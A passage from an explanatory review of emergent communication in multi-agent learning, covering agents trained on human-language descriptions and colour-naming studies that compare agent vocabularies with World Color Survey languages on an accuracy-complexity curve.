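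People could also communicate with the language-trained agents directly. When the researchers inserted a message announcing prey to the north, the agents became more likely to move north. The effect of "West" was less clear because the agents already tended to move west. Teams assembled from separately trained groups were only moderately less successful, because all the agents had learned the same language.

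These symbols are easy to compare with English because people chose their meanings. If the researchers found that "North" correlated with prey being in the north, they would learn that the training had worked, not that agents tend to invent words for directions. The programmers also decided what was worth talking about by having the program mention only things that mattered for the task, whereas the other agents had to discover this themselves.

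This influence also appears in the agents' internal representations. Toquebiau and colleagues grouped these representations by the program's descriptions and calculated a silhouette score, which is close to 1 if items in each group lie close together and far from other groups, and around 0 if the groups overlap. The language-trained agents scored 0.59, and the agents trained to approximate the descriptions scored 0.06. Missing labels are a problem here too, because the groups came from the language that only the language-trained agents had learned to speak, and a well-organized code based on other distinctions would also have scored low.

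Agents that learned human language but could not send messages still did better than agents that neither learned it nor communicated, so some of the advantage came from learning what to pay attention to. The better performance therefore doesn't prove that human language makes a better code.

Researchers can keep some independence by teaching agents a language only partly and seeing where they depart from it. Lazaridou and colleagues did something close to this with the sender that learned English object names but still used a wrong one for about half the targets it could have named correctly. The game itself produced those departures, and an English dictionary can't explain them. Researchers could also leave some concepts out of the lessons and check whether agents develop symbols for them.

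### Colour naming

Comparison has worked best for colour. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used data from the World Color Survey, which recorded how speakers of 110 languages in nonindustrialized societies named the same 330 colour chips. Languages divide these chips very differently, so the researchers asked how well each language solves a problem that all languages share, rather than treating any one language's words as correct.

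The problem is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A language with one colour word is as simple as possible and conveys nothing. A language with a word for every chip is exact, but its words carry 8.4 bits each. The calculation, which Zaslavsky and colleagues had developed for human languages, works as follows:

1. Describe each chip by three numbers in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances approximate how different colours look to people.
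2. Represent what a speaker has in mind as a blur around the chip, which puts most weight on that colour and some on its neighbours.
3. Measure complexity as I(M;W), the mutual information between these blurred meanings and the words.
4. Measure accuracy as I(U;W), the mutual information between the words and the colours the speaker might have in mind.
5. Find the naming systems that minimise I(M;W) − β I(U;W). The number β, which is at least 1, sets how much accuracy counts, and varying it traces a curve of the best possible accuracy at every level of complexity.

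No language can lie above the curve. The distance below it measures how much accuracy a language wastes.

This standard can work without labels. For example, a language might have to describe four equally common colours: crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt. A speaker who means crimson puts 60 per cent of the weight on crimson and 40 per cent on scarlet, and the other colours share weight with their nearest neighbours in the same way. One language has a word for crimson and scarlet and another for navy and cobalt. A second language groups crimson with cobalt and scarlet with navy. Both have a complexity of 1 bit, but the first has an accuracy of 1 bit and the second only 0.03 bits, because its words mix colours that look nothing alike. With random distractors, both languages would win the referential game equally often, just as codes A and B did. The curve separates them without anyone supplying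 the words "red" and "blue".

Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a referential game with one distractor and up to 1,024 symbols, more than enough for each chip to have its own. They varied how different the target and the distractor had to be, which imitates communities that need finer or coarser distinctions. In the 60 successful runs, the agents' languages came as close to the curve as human languages do and fell on the same short stretch of it, towards the simple end. Their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits.

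The agents settled on simple languages even though winning every game took more complex ones. Chaabouni and colleagues used a clustering method to build naming systems that won every game, and these needed at least 3.1 to 5.4 bits of complexity, depending on the game's difficulty. The most successful agents used only 2.2 to 2.7 bits and won 95 to 99 per cent of games. When the researchers let the agents send increasingly continuous messages, the languages became more complex and eventually inefficient. Discrete symbols therefore seem to be an important cause of the similarity with human languages. The researchers suggest that this holds for discrete communication in general and doesn't depend on human biology.

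Some of the agreement may come from the set-up. The agents received colours as CIELAB coordinates, so their input already reflected which colours look alike to people. The game also excluded distractors that were too similar to the target, which favours words that each cover neighbouring colours. In the example with four colours, if the distractor always came from the other pair of neighbours, agents using the first language would win every game and agents using the second would win only 75 per cent. These features could explain why the agents grouped similar colours together, but they don't explain as easily why the agents' languages stopped at the same level of complexity as people's.

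Two languages can also sit at the same point near the curve but divide the colours differently. Chaabouni and colleagues compared the divisions directly and found some differences and some common features. One common feature was that the region each word covered tended to be convex, meaning that a colour between two colours with the same name usually has that name too. The result shows that the agents' languages are efficient in the way human ones are, but it does not provide a translation for each symbol.

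Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, found that agents learning by trial and error also arrived at colour vocabularies with a near-optimal trade-off. They argue that their approach is not specific to colour. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* describes a colour game in which the speaker sees a noisy version of the target, and compares the agents' languages with both the human data and the calculated optimum.

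### What most games lack

The colour studies combine three things that rarely occur together: a space of meanings where distances make sense for both people and agents, data from many human languages on the same items, and a limit on performance that applies to all the languages. The table shows how other kinds of game compare.

| Material | Shared space of meanings | Human data on the same items | Common limit |
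|---|---|---|---|
| Colour chips | CIELAB | Names in 110 languages | Accuracy for a given complexity |
| Verb-like attributes | Grid of root, tense and person | Spanish and Arabic verb forms | None |
| Photographs | Depends on the vision network | Captions, mostly in English | None |
| Abstract attribute lists | Designed by the researchers | None | Possible to calculate |
| Pong and collecting games | Depends on the task | None | None |

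For abstract attributes, a researcher knows how often each item occurs and can decide how similar any two items are, so the accuracy curve can be computed. However, people have no established words for attribute 3 with value 5, so there is no human data to plot on the curve. People readily describe photographs, but nobody knows how to measure the distance between two everyday scenes in a way that suits every speaker and every network. Although asking speakers of many languages to describe the same photographs would supply the missing human data, the similarity between photographs would still depend on the choice of network.
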